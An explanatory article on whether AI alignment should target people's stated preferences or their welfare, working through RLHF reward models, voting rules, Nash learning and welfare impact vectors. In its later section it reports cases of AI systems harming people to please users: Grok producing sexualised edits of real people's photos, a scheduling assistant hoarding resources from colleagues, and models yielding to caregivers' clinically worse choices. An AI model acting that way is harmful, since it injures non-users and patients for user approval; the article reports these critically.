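# Welfare or stated preferences as the target for AI systems that affect many people

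## The two criteria and the terms they use

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to behave as people want them to, or as they ought to. When one person directs one system, the difficulty is mostly in finding out what that person wants and building a system that does it. But many systems affect large numbers of people who disagree. A program that ranks patients for donated kidneys helps one patient by passing over another. A chatbot that answers questions about vaccines will please some people and dismay others. Designers then need a standard for how well a system is aligned with everyone it affects, and two standards recur in the literature. Under a preference-based criterion, a system is well aligned to the extent that its behaviour matches the combined stated preferences of the people consulted. Under a welfare-based criterion, it is well aligned to the extent that its deployed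 behaviour leaves the people it affects well off, by some stated rule for combining their welfare.

The two can give opposite answers. Suppose a model can reply to some question with response A or response B. Of every 10 people, 6 prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility and 4 prefer B to A by 4 units, where utility is a number standing for how good an option is for a person. Ask everyone which response they prefer and A wins by 60% to 40%. Now add up what people gain and lose, on average, if the model gives A instead of B:

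$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 4 = -1.0$$

Average welfare is lower under A than under B, so B is better by the welfare criterion, provided that units of welfare are comparable between people. The sum of welfare depends on how strong each person's preference is, which a count of how many people prefer each option ignores.

In this example, a small group with a strong preference opposes a large group with a weak one. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, identify this pattern as the worst case for a family of voting-like training methods, but report that it did not generally arise in the four sets of real choices they examined. The example therefore shows that the criteria can conflict but doesn't establish how often they do.

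### What is good for a person, and what an evaluator checks

Arguments about "preferences versus welfare" often merge two disagreements. One is about what makes a life go well for the person living it. The other is about whether to evaluate a system by its agreement with collected judgments or by its effects on each person once it is running.

Philosophers mostly sort theories of what makes a life go well into three kinds, following a division Derek Parfit set out in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls this division standard but argues against it. Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists hold that it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires over its whole length. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

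A user who asks a chatbot about her short story may prefer praise to the truth. *Positive Alignment* (2026) uses this kind of case to argue that preferences and well-being diverge. A hedonist will favour praise if it gives her more pleasure in the long run. A desire theorist has to know whether the user wants to feel good this evening or to write well, and how much each desire matters in her life as a whole. A list theorist whose list includes knowledge has a reason to favour honest criticism even if the user never comes to want it.

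Economists mostly side with the desire theorists, partly for practical reasons. According to the entry *Well-Being* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pleasure and pain are hard to measure and even harder to compare across people, so economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which people's choices could reveal. A paper in this tradition may therefore use "welfare" to mean satisfied preferences throughout.

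A weaker position treats satisfied preferences as a proxy for welfare. Li (2026) describes theories of this kind in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* and notes the standard complaint that people may hold preferences because they are misinformed or have adapted to hard circumstances. Someone who thinks satisfied preferences *are* welfare and someone who thinks they usually *indicate* it can run the same calculation on the same data, but only the second will accept evidence that the people whose preferences were satisfied are still faring badly.

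The other disagreement is about what to look for in a deployed system's behaviour, not about whether to examine that behaviour or the training data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, insist that alignment has to be evaluated on deployed behaviour, and they look for agreement with human judgments. An evaluator using a welfare-based criterion examines the same behaviour and estimates how much better or worse off it leaves each person.

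Answers to the two questions can combine in any way. Wojtowicz and colleagues, for example, judge a model entirely by its effects. For each choice the deployed model faces, they take the difference in a person's utility between the two options and multiply it by the model's chance of picking the first option minus one half. The average over all such choices is that person's welfare, measured against a model that flips a coin. In the running example, a model that always gives A produces a welfare of 1 × ½ = 0.5 for each member of the majority and −4 × ½ = −2 for each member of the minority, for an average of 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.5. A model that always gives B produces an average of +0.5. The gap between the two models is the same 1.0 as before.

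Wojtowicz and colleagues infer the utilities in that calculation from preferences. Using data on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot responses, they fitted a set of utilities to each participant's choices between pairs of options. Preferences are both the evidence and the account of what is good for a person, but the criterion is welfare-based because it scores the consequences for each individual. Conversely, a company could ask annotators which of two answers is better for a patient's health, an item on almost any objective list, and then score its model by how often it agrees with them. That score would not measure what happened to any patient.

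How a company combines people's answers does not show which criterion it holds. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separates the procedure for aggregating answers from the standard that makes an outcome right. A designer who cares only about welfare might still run a simple vote, because votes are easy to run and estimates of welfare are poor.

### Whose preferences, and of what kind

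A user is someone who operates the system. An annotator is someone whose judgments of model outputs a developer collects for training. A stakeholder is anyone the system's behaviour affects, whether or not they use it or gave feedback on it. For a kidney-allocation program, the user might be a hospital, the annotators might be members of the public answering a survey, and the patients on the waiting list are stakeholders who may be neither users nor annotators.

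Training extrapolates far beyond the judgments of a few annotators. Halpern and colleagues list three extrapolations: from the responses annotators saw to responses they did not see, from a curated set of prompts to new ones, and from the sampled annotators to the broad population of users. Applying the judgments to stakeholders who never use the system requires extrapolating even further.

If a developer happens to recruit 8 of every 10 annotators from the group that mildly prefers A, the count goes from 60–40 to 80–20, but the effect of each response on people outside the labelling pool does not change. Wojtowicz and colleagues make the related point that ordinary training from feedback already determines how much weight each person gets, through who enters the pool. Their own welfare figures cover the people who supplied the choices, and others only to the extent that they resemble those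 people. A welfare-based criterion also requires a decision about whose interests count. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whether to include those of people not yet born and of animals.

A stated preference is what a person says or clicks when asked which option they prefer. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's behaviour when the choice has consequences, such as which product they buy or which video they watch to the end. The literature does not use the terms consistently. Li classifies the data behind alignment methods as revealed preferences, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe direct comparisons between options as stated preferences. The second usage fits annotation better, because an annotator who clicks on a response usually does not face the consequences of that choice.

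An informed preference is what a person would want if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the need for this concept with a young man who has trained as a monk since early childhood. Offered work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery, he chooses to stay, with no idea what the alternatives are like. His choice is sincere but may still be worse for him. Gabriel points out that nobody can observe informed preferences, so a designer who uses them has to correct the preferences people actually show, and justify that correction separately. Informed people can also want things that harm themselves or others.

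Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish preferences by what they are about. *Welfare preferences* are a person's preferences over outcomes based only on how those outcomes affect their own welfare. *All-things-considered preferences* are about what is best overall, including moral and social considerations. *Elicited preferences* are whatever an alignment technique collects, which may be either of these or something else.

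Their example is a survey that asks users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. The result is a fair measure of the users' immediate welfare but a poor measure of whether such a model should exist, because the question left out the law, the writers, and the users' own views about the writers.

Much of the feedback used to train chatbots comes from annotators who typically answer a narrow question, such as how well a response follows its instructions or whether it is harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these answers goodness-of-a-kind judgments. They measure neither welfare nor stated preferences. Someone can judge a response to be an excellent set of instructions without having any personal stake in it.

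The distinction also affects how to interpret the welfare figures of Wojtowicz and colleagues. When a person compares two responses to her own question, her choice may reflect her own welfare. Her choice in a hypothetical trolley problem is closer to a moral judgment about what should happen to others, since the outcome doesn't affect her. The same formula counts both choices as "welfare". In the trolley case, the number measures how far the model acts on her moral views, which a hedonist or a list theorist would hesitate to count as part of her welfare.

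### Utilities and the rules that combine them

Utilities are ordinal if only their ranking counts, and cardinal if the size of the differences counts too. For a member of the majority in the running example, "A = 1, B = 0" and "A = 100, B = 3" are the same ordinal utilities because both rank A above B. Economists usually get cardinal utilities from choices under risk. If someone is indifferent between a middling option for certain and a coin flip between the best and the worst, the middling option's utility is halfway between the other two. The vote for A needs only ordinal utilities, but the sum that favours B needs cardinal ones.

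A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one ranking of outcomes. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, work with three, and their opening example shows how they differ. Half the population gets 1 from option X, ½ from option Y and 0 from option Z. The other half gets 0, ½ and 1. Taking one person from each half:

- The utilitarian rule adds the utilities: X gives 1 + 0 = 1, Y gives ½ + ½ = 1, Z gives 0 + 1 = 1, a three-way tie.
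- The egalitarian rule takes the lowest utility: X gives 0, Y gives ½, Z gives 0, so Y wins.
- The Nash rule multiplies them: X gives 1 × 0 = 0, Y gives ½ × ½ = ¼, Z gives 0 × 1 = 0, so Y wins.

Pooled votes cannot reveal the compromise, because each pair of options splits the population evenly. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a developer should record which party gave each answer, learn each party's utilities separately, and only then choose the rule for combining them.

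The usual technical argument for adding up people's utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' version, if every person and the AI system obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem does not determine the weights.

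The choice of rule also matters in the running example. Addition requires only differences in welfare, such as the figures 1 and 4, but the egalitarian rule requires levels. Suppose the majority stands at 11 under A and 10 under B, and the minority at 1 under A and 5 under B. The lowest level is 1 under A and 5 under B, so the egalitarian rule favours B. If the minority instead stands at 20 under A and 24 under B, the lowest level is 11 under A and 10 under B, and the rule favours A. The preferences and their strengths are identical in both cases. The instruction to "judge by welfare" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a rule, and under the egalitarian rule it can give the same result as the vote.

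### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Halpern and colleagues describe in three steps, is the standard way to train a language model on people's preferences.

Developers first collect comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Together, the annotators make many thousands of these choices.

They then fit a reward model, a function that assigns a score to any response. The fit relies on an assumption about how choices come from utilities, the Bradley–Terry model:

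$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

where $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ are the utilities of the two responses and $\beta$ is choice precision, the factor that says how reliably a person picks the option with the higher utility. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is a coin flip, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost never picks the worse option. At $\beta = 1$, a member of the majority in the running example picks A about 73% of the time and a member of the minority picks B about 98% of the time. The 60–40 tally belongs to the case of very high precision, in which everybody always clicks on the response they prefer. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the observed clicks most probable, with the scores in the place of $u$ and $\beta$ usually set to 1. If 60% of the clicks are for A, the fitted score of A exceeds that of B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

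Finally, developers train the language model to maximise the score of its responses minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. In the idealised solution, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times $e^{t r}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $t$ controls how strongly training favours high scores. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the trained model gives A 60% of the time with $t = 1$, about 88% with $t = 5$, and about 98% with $t = 10$. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can turn a small gap in scores into a large shift in behaviour.

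The fitted score is 0.41 higher for A, but average utility is 1.0 higher for B. The formula describes a single person who wavers between two options, so a developer who fits one set of scores to everybody's clicks is treating ten people who disagree as one person who chooses A 60% of the time.

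## The case for matching stated preferences

One argument for following people's own preferences comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders who interfere in a person's own affairs have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case. An AI developer is an extreme example of such an outsider. For instance, a developer might decide that a chatbot should give patients gentle answers, without knowing that one patient asked for a blunt prognosis because she has a will to write or a child to tell.

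Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up people's utilities, also defended a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for that person. On this view, an outsider who overrides those wants cannot claim to be serving the person's truer good. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden criticises a milder paternalism, in which some behavioural economists propose to work out what people would choose if they were free of bias and steer them towards it. Sugden argues that psychology gives little reason to believe that a consistent set of preferences lies underneath the biases. If he is right, someone who tries to correct another person's preferences may be substituting their own.

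These arguments don't all support the same policy. Mill's argument covers matters that mainly concern the person choosing, which excludes a vote on how a chatbot should answer other people. Harsanyi's concerns informed preferences and excludes malicious ones. A click on one of two responses is only weak evidence of informed preferences, and people sometimes state preferences for things that harm them.

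Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) applies the idea to AI by proposing machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. Such a machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. The uncertainty matters for safety because it gives the machine a reason to ask people what they want and to let them switch it off. Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about in how the future goes, including the lives of others. The designer doesn't have to choose a theory of the good life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that defenders of the approach, including Russell, acknowledge its difficulties: preferences change, some are antisocial, behaviour is hard to interpret, and different people's preferences have to be combined somehow.

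Stated preferences also have practical advantages. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, observe that people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to rank many answers or write a model answer themselves. The resulting records are also easy to audit, because an outsider who has the prompts, responses and clicks can recount the votes. In the running example, anyone can check that 6 people in 10 chose A. The claim that the other 4 care four times as much depends on an analyst's model of their utilities, so an outsider cannot check it just by recounting votes.

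Counting each person once also avoids any judgment about who feels more. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for two options, simple majority voting is the only rule that meets three conditions. The result must stay the same if voters swap ballots. It must not depend on how the options are labelled. If an option is winning or tied and one voter shifts in its favour, that option must win. Someone who accepts these conditions has to choose A in the running example.

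Harsanyi and Russell would not accept equal votes alone, since both favour adding up satisfied preferences, which gives strong preferences more weight. So a person can defer entirely to people's preferences and still reject equal votes. The best reason for equal votes is that estimates of how strongly each group feels are hard to trust. Whoever makes those estimates has power over the outcome, and each group has a motive to dispute them.

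### How a reward model combines the votes

May's theorem covers only two options. A chatbot can give countless responses to a prompt, and with three or more options, reasonable voting rules can produce different winners. Most developers have in effect chosen a rule without discussing it, by fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the canonical kind. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that such a model ranks responses by the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule.

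The proof is short. Take one prompt with $m$ possible responses, and suppose annotators compare every pair equally often. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who choose response $y$ over response $z$. Suppose also that the reward is unrestricted, meaning that the developer can give each response any score $r(y)$ without affecting the other scores. Write $\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$ for the share that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and choice precision set to 1. The best-fitting scores minimise

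$$L = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

Now raise $r(y)$ slightly. The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, and $P(z \succ y) = 1 - P(y \succ z)$, so the part of $L$ that comes from the pair $y, z$ changes at the rate

$$\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z),$$

which is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the best fit, these differences must add up to zero across all the rivals of $y$:

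$$\sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z) = \sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

Count the comparison of $y$ with itself as a tie, which adds ½ to each side, and divide by $m$. The left side becomes the Borda score $B(y)$, the chance that $y$ beats a response drawn at random:

$$B(y) = f\big(r(y)\big), \qquad f(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{z} \sigma\big(t - r(z)\big).$$

The function $f$ is the same for every response and always increases with $t$, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees that a best fit exists without changing the ranking by Borda score.

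Adding a response C to the running example shows how this can go against the majority. C is a clumsier version of B, and everyone prefers B to it. The 6 people who favour A rank the responses A, B, C. The other 4 rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Share preferring it to A | to B | to C | Average over its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

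A is the first choice of 60% of people and beats each rival by 60 to 40, but B has the highest Borda score. With C's fitted reward set to 0, A's is about 1.24 and B's about 1.55, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% chose A. If the original model gave all three responses equally often and the developer trains it with the strength $t = 5$ from the earlier calculation, the trained model gives B more than four times as often as A.

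B also has the higher average welfare in the running example, but this depends on what C happens to be. If C were instead a clumsier version of A, the 6 might rank A, C, B and the 4 might rank B, A, C. A's average would then be 80% and B's 40%, even though nobody's feelings about A and B had changed.

Some people will like the Borda count because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, it favours responses that are broadly acceptable over responses that a narrow majority loves and others reject. Nobody ranks B last, whereas 4 people in 10 rank A last. The standard complaint is that such rules favour bland answers.

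A small change in data handling can reverse the outcome. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce each pair of responses to a single label, the response most annotators preferred, before fitting the reward. This produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many rivals it beats in a majority vote. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins. Two developers could have the same click data, both claim to match stated preferences, and train their models towards different answers.

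### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a method that gives no response a score of its own. They first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. They then search for a policy, meaning a rule for how often to give each response, that no other policy beats on average. If $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random person prefers a response drawn from policy $\pi$ to one drawn from policy $\pi'$, the target is

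$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The formula finds the rival that does best against each policy, then picks the policy that does best against its strongest rival. Every policy ties with an identical copy of itself, so none can guarantee more than one half. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that some policy does guarantee one half. Two players who both adopt it are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by switching.

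When one response beats every other in a majority vote, the Nash policy always gives that response. In the example with A, B and C, it always gives A, and it would do the same without C.

Sometimes no response beats all the others in a majority vote. Munos and colleagues describe a population with three types of people and three responses, here called D, E and F. Each type has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. If 30% of people firmly prefer E to D, 35% prefer D to F, and 35% prefer F to E, and the indifferent people split evenly, then E beats D with 65% of the vote, D beats F with 67.5%, and F beats E with 67.5%, so each response loses to another.

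A reward model still has to rank the responses. D wins an average share of 51.25% against the other two, F wins 50% and E wins 48.75%, so a model trained hard on this reward would give D nearly every time. If the first group grew to 40% and the others shrank to 30% each, the model would switch to E. The Nash policy gives D and E 35% of the time each and F 30% of the time, and these shares change only gradually as the groups change size. Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than a single answer does. That is true across the population as a whole, but each user still gets one response, and someone who firmly prefers E to D will get D about a third of the time.

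In training, the language model and an opponent each produce a response, and the reward is the preference model's estimate of which one wins. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the original model and the current one. As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty keeps the model close to where it started. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that the guarantee of winning at least half the time holds only if such penalties are negligible. Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising text. They used a language model to compare the summaries, so they measured agreement with that model's judgments.

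Nash learning is a better fit than the Borda count for someone who believes in equal votes. It also fully restores the conflict in the running example, because the model always gives A even though 4 people lose by it.

### Near-duplicate responses

Adding C to the running example changed the result of reward learning, even though C added no information about A and B. This problem is likely with language models because they tend to word the same answer in many ways. Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one barely changes any existing score, and the two similar responses get nearly the same score. They prove that standard Bradley–Terry reward learning lacks this property.

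In the circle of D, E and F, for example, E beats D. If a developer happens to also collect a paraphrase of D that people find exactly as good as D, E has two rivals that it beats instead of one. E's average share then rises from 48.75% to about 54%, while D's falls to about 51%, which moves E from last place to first.

Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small experiment on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data scored descriptions about romance highest, but after they added near-duplicates, descriptions about art scored highest. Procaccia and colleagues caution that this example doesn't indicate how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

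The proposed fix gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. Each response is a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and its weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison between two responses counts in proportion to the product of their weights. For example, three responses at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth response placed close to the third takes most of the third's weight. Together they have a weight of 0.42, while the first two keep 0.34 and 0.24. In the Paris experiment, the weighted method gave roughly the same rewards with and without the clones.

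The proof assumes many comparisons for every pair of responses, but in practice a newly generated response may appear in only one comparison. Halpern and colleagues raise the deeper difficulty that the guarantee depends on the chosen measure of similarity, so somebody still has to decide when two responses count as the same answer. For example, "take the medicine" and "don't take the medicine" differ by only a word or two but give opposite advice.

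Nash learning handles exact copies of a response without modification, because the copies can split the probability that a single response would have had. According to Halpern and colleagues, near-copies can still change the result, however close they are to the original.

### When everyone agrees and the reward disagrees

The Borda result assumed that each response could have any score. A real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it computes every score from features of the text using one set of parameters. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest version, a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of the features. They proved that the best-fitting linear reward can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The result holds for Bradley–Terry fitting and for a broad family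 of similar methods. If each response can have any score, Bradley–Terry fitting always follows a unanimous preference.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure using a case with only one annotator. As an illustration, suppose the reward model takes two features as input, detail and warmth. Response G has detail 1 and warmth 0, response H has 0 for both, and response K has detail −0.1 and warmth 0.1. The annotator values detail at 0.5 and warmth at 1, so she ranks G first (worth 0.5 to her), then K (0.05), then H (0).

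We can fit a linear reward to the annotator's three choices, with a cap on the overall size of the weights. Two of the three comparisons involve G, which is much more detailed than the others, so the fit is best when nearly all the weight goes to detail. The best weights are about 1.00 for detail and 0.05 for warmth. They give G a reward of about 1, H a reward of 0 and K a reward of about −0.09, which wrongly ranks K below H. Weights in the annotator's own proportions would order all three correctly, but they would fit worse because the model would assign lower probabilities to her choices in the two comparisons with G.

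In this example the cap is imposed by hand, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that disagreement among annotators has a similar effect. Larger weights make the model more confident, and a model that is confident about a disputed pair assigns a very low probability to some annotators' clicks, so fitting the model to those clicks limits the weights. The original proof by Ge and colleagues uses two opposed groups and no cap. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) found a wrong value in that proof, but they say that the corrected proof still establishes the result.

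Ge and colleagues propose a different rule as a repair, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It counts how many rivals each response beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it picks the response with the most such wins that some linear reward could place there, given the positions already filled and every unanimous preference. The rule respects unanimity, and it reproduces the majority's ranking whenever a consistent one exists and a linear reward can express it. Applying the rule requires knowing which preferences are unanimous and which way each majority leans, which a developer would have to estimate from samples. The guarantee also assumes that a linear reward can describe each annotator's own ranking.

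A more flexible reward model can still violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy show this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks of any fixed width if their parameters have a suitable limit. They suggest changing the data instead. If comparisons point equally in all directions of the feature space and the two responses always differ by the same amount, a linear reward satisfies unanimity under some further assumptions, though it can still contradict a consistent majority. Nasipuri and colleagues let each response's reward depart a little from the linear formula and look for the smallest departures that satisfy the voting axioms. Only the linear part can score new responses, so they also train that part to make fewer errors. On one dataset of real annotators, the linear part produced 16% fewer violations of unanimity and majority preference than the usual linear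 fit.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The impossibility proofs show that bad cases exist, but not that they are common in large reward models, and hundreds of annotators will rarely be unanimous about anything. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem is more realistic when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response that is worse on all three could then get the higher reward. A supporter of matching stated preferences can treat these failures, like the clone problem, as faults in the method, since someone who wants a model to follow the votes has good reason to want them counted properly.

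### Who gets asked

Even a perfect count of preferences covers only the people who stated them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This makes its answers slightly better for most users but seriously harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

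The natural reply is to ask more people, or to reweight the answers already collected. Suppose 80% of the customers are high-income and vote against the grant information, and 20% are low-income and vote for it. If low-income students make up 60% of all applicants, the company can count each low-income answer three times and each high-income answer as half. The vote becomes 60 to 40 in favour. Researchers have also recruited more widely from the start. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues gathered feedback on language models from 1,500 people born in 75 countries.

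Reweighting works only if the company records who its annotators are and knows whom the chatbot will affect. It can't recover the views of a group that nobody asked, and it can't help a group that is a minority of the people affected. If low-income students are 40% of applicants, they lose 60 to 40 even in an accurate sample, the same margin by which B loses to A.

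## The case for judging a system by its effects on people's welfare

Even a fair vote can leave the Pell Grant out of the college chatbot's answers. Anyone who thinks the chatbot would then be badly aligned needs a standard that depends on what happens to the low-income students, however few there are. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) describe such a standard, which they call social alignment. A system has social alignment if it pursues the broader goals of society and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They contrast this with direct alignment, where a system pursues the goals of its operator, meaning whoever creates, runs and controls it, regardless of what it does to anyone else.

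In one example, a developer called Mark trains a recommendation model to keep people engaged with a social network, and the model also makes its users more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, the model has failed at direct alignment, because the goal he gave it was narrower than what he cared about. If he finds out and carries on, the model is doing what he wants and the failure is one of social alignment, even though the model and its effect on the public are the same in both cases.

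Economists call an effect like this an externality because it falls on people who neither agreed to it nor are compensated for it. A system can have externalities and still be socially aligned. Korinek and Balwit think that a system that displaces some jobs may be well worth running if it creates enough value, and they note that a company's better product harms its competitors in a way most societies accept. Social alignment depends on the balance of benefits and harms across everyone affected, which one could in principle calculate with a social welfare function.

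Korinek and Balwit doubt that any society could supply a complete function of this kind, because its members disagree about too much. In practice, they call a system socially aligned if it never goes against a ranking on which society broadly agrees. This standard rules out active discrimination against minorities, for example, but it gives no answer in the running example, where people split 60–40 between response A and response B. A welfare-based criterion is more ambitious because it gives an answer there too. It also carries the risk that a well-meaning person will act on a mistaken idea of what society wants, which Korinek and Balwit say makes that person in effect a dictator.

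### People who never use the system

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X tagged its chatbot, Grok, under photos of real people and asked for edits such as "put her in a bikini". Grok complied in many cases (PetaPixel, *UK Regulators Open Investigation into X’s Grok Amid Nudify Scandal*, 2026), and the results appeared in public. The research group AI Forensics examined a week of posts that mentioned Grok and found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those images were of people who appeared to be women (Computer Weekly, *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Canada's privacy commissioner later found that the sexual deepfakes broke the country's privacy law (Karadeglija,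 *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026).

The users in these exchanges got the pictures they asked for, so Grok would have scored highly on a measure of their preferences. It would also have scored highly with annotators who judged only how well each response followed instructions. Neither score would have included the harm to the people in the photos, who took no part in the exchanges.

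Defenders of stated preferences can reply that the company should have asked the public, most of whom would presumably have voted against such a feature. That is a good reply, so the Grok case mainly counts against consulting only users. People can also condemn what Grok did without adding up welfare. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* proposes, as a simple starting point for oversight, that an AI agent should not do anything that would be illegal for its user to do.

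Legal rules and public votes help less when the harm is small and spread out. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a scheduling assistant that serves a manager by repeatedly reserving scarce meeting rooms and popular time slots. The manager is satisfied, but her colleagues find it harder to coordinate their own work and may never learn why. The assistant breaks no law, and a vote on the matter is unlikely. An evaluator would notice the problem only by looking at how the colleagues fare.

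Some of those affected by an AI system cannot state a preference. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tests language models on 450 patient cases from elder care, paediatrics and veterinary medicine, in which the user is the patient's caregiver. The test keeps the facts about the patient fixed and varies what the caregiver wants. Models switched to inappropriate care substantially more often when the caregiver preferred a clinically worse option than when the conversation was neutral. These failures accumulated as the conversation went on, and some could have caused moderate or severe harm.

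The test also compares matched cases in which either the patient or the caregiver expresses the preference, and the models' responses differ little overall. This matters because the argument from Mill's *On Liberty* gives a reason to defer to a patient who turns down a treatment, since she is deciding about her own life, but not to a caregiver who turns it down on her behalf. The benchmark's standard of "appropriate care" comes from clinical sources and not from anyone's preferences, so it is closer to an objective list than to a count of satisfied desires.

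### One vector for all of a model's effects

To apply a welfare-based criterion, an evaluator has to work out how the model's answers to every question affect each person, for perhaps thousands of people. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to compress this information into a short list of numbers if each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features.

Suppose the features are detail and warmth. A person's preference vector, $\theta_n$, lists how much person $n$ values each one. For each choice $z$ that the deployed model faces, let $\alpha_z$ be the features of the first response minus those of the second. Person $n$ then prefers the first response by $\theta_n \cdot \alpha_z$, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results (their inner product). If $p_z$ is the model's chance of giving the first response, the impact vector is the average

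$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z - \tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\big].$$

It shows how much more of each feature the model delivers than a model that flips a coin. Person $n$'s welfare, on the same coin-flip scale as before, is

$$U_n = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z - \tfrac12)\,\theta_n\cdot\alpha_z\big] = \theta_n \cdot \psi.$$

The second step works because $\theta_n$ is the same for every choice and can come outside the average. If a model's impact is 0.3 for detail and −0.1 for warmth, a person who values detail at 0.5 and warmth at 1 gets 0.5 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = +0.05 in welfare. Someone who values warmth at 1 and doesn't care about detail gets −0.1. These two impacts are all the evaluator needs to know about the model to calculate anyone's welfare.

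The possible impacts form a convex set, meaning that any point on a straight line between two possible impacts is also possible. This is because two models can be combined into a third that uses each of them half the time. Its chance of giving any response is the average of theirs, so its impact lies halfway between theirs. With a finite number of questions, the set is a solid with flat faces that is symmetrical around zero, which is the impact of the coin-flipping model.

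Average welfare is the average preference vector times the impact, $\bar\theta\cdot\psi$. Because it is linear in the impact, it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set, and each corner is a model that answers every question the same way each time. The best model for average welfare gives the response with the higher average utility on each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues justify averaging with Harsanyi's theorem, and they interpret decisive choices as strong preferences when they estimate the utilities.

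Real models can't set their answer to each question separately. In this framework, a model has one weight for each feature, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns those weights into its answers to every question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this restriction excludes only the outer boundary of the set of impacts. Every impact inside the set can be produced exactly by some choice of weights. A designer can get as close to the boundary as they like, but only by making the weights larger and larger.

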